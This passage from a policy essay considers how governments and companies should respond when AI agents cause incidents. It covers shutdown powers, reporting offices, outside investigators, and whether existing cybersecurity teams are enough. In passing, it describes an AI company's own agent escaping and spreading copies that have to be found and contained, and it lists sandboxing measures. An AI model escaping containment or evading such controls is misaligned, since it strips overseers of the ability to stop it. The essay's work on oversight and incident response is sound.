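CERT/CC's defenders argued that victims confided in it because it could not punish them. That argument still holds for a company like Hugging Face, whose only reason to hide the attack was to protect its reputation. The argument is weaker for an AI company whose own agent has escaped. That company may be the only one with the logs and the ability to shut the agent down, and it has a commercial reason to keep its model running. If it said it needed another day, a team that can only persuade could not compel it to act sooner.

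An agency with the power to order a shutdown could also do harm. Businesses and hospitals may depend on the same model, and switching it off for everybody would be a little like closing the mailbridges in 1988. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that an organization that cannot tell how far an AI incident has spread may suspend far more than necessary. A general shutdown order might also not have been enough for OpenAI's responders, who had to disable hundreds of message stores as well as shut down models.

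The best compromise would be a narrow emergency power that lets an agency order a company to revoke particular keys, preserve records and search its logs for a victim's evidence. Stopping a whole model would need a higher standard. The team that takes confidential reports could stay separate from the office that gives these orders, as CERT/CC stayed separate from regulators.

### One center or many

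An AI company that follows all the rules and advice could end up notifying the task force, CISA, the National Security Agency, NIST, the EU, California and the victims. Each has a good reason to want the information, but the people filling out the forms are also likely to be the ones who understand the agent, and the paperwork would take time they need to stop it. Warnings can also slow down as they pass between centers, as they did with ILOVEYOU.

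A common form and a single office to receive reports would help more than a single response center, which would not solve this because no one place will have experts on every model, bank, server company and country. The office could forward each report immediately and leave the response to whoever knows the systems concerned. Michael's planned system could become this office for AI companies. It would also need to take reports from victims and have links abroad, since the July incidents already involved American companies and a British government institute.

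### Government staff or outside experts

Government staff have access to intelligence and can give legal orders, but most of the people who understand how a particular model behaves work for its developer. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective, but that keeping the public's trust also requires the government and others to take part. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and companies that run critical infrastructure, as well as AI companies. This consultation may improve policy, but it won't put anyone on call to respond to an incident.

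*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is introducing a new process for employees to report safety problems internally. This could help a worried engineer reach someone with authority, but the company would still be investigating itself.

Outsiders are therefore most valuable for investigation, because the company has a conflict of interest, and company staff are most valuable for stopping the agent, because they have the access. In 1988, Stan Zanarotti and Ted Ts'o could start work as soon as they had a copy of the worm, but an outside expert investigating a hosted model would need a confidentiality agreement, access to transcripts and perhaps a version of the model whose safeguards would not block the analysis. Lawyers could take weeks to settle these terms, so the company and the outside experts have to agree on them before an incident.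 The federal guidance advises developers to work with independent auditors and evaluators as part of their preparation.

### Whether existing cybersecurity teams are enough

Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the recent failures came from faulty testing environments, not from models outsmarting the people running them. He argues that companies could have prevented these failures by following years-old cybersecurity standards. Much of the federal guidance supports this view, since it resembles what a good security engineer would have said about any untrusted program. It tells developers to give agents only the access they need, restrict their connections to a list of approved addresses, and run each test on a machine they use only once.

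Relying on existing teams is also practical because they already have night shifts, contacts and experience with break-ins. A new organization would need years to build these up and might see few serious AI incidents in the meantime.

But Thallam's argument is mainly about prevention. Companies had reliable advice about passwords and unpatched software long before 1988, and they still needed somebody to call when they had not followed it. Thallam himself suggests that Congress could require companies to report incidents.

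Japan AISI argues that existing frameworks, including NIST's standard guide to incident response, do not adequately cover systems whose reasons people cannot observe and whose abnormal behavior they may not be able to control. It proposes judging AI systems by how well people can see what they are doing and contain them. NIST evidently accepts that its guide needs work, since it plans an update.

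Existing teams can probably handle most of what happens on a victim's machines. They need help on the developer's side, where somebody has to find every copy of an agent, judge whether a model is likely to repeat its behavior, and decide when testing can safely restart. These teams may also miss incidents that involve no break-in. A cybersecurity team that examined the Philadelphia police department's computers after the false tip would have had no reason to think anything was wrong with them.
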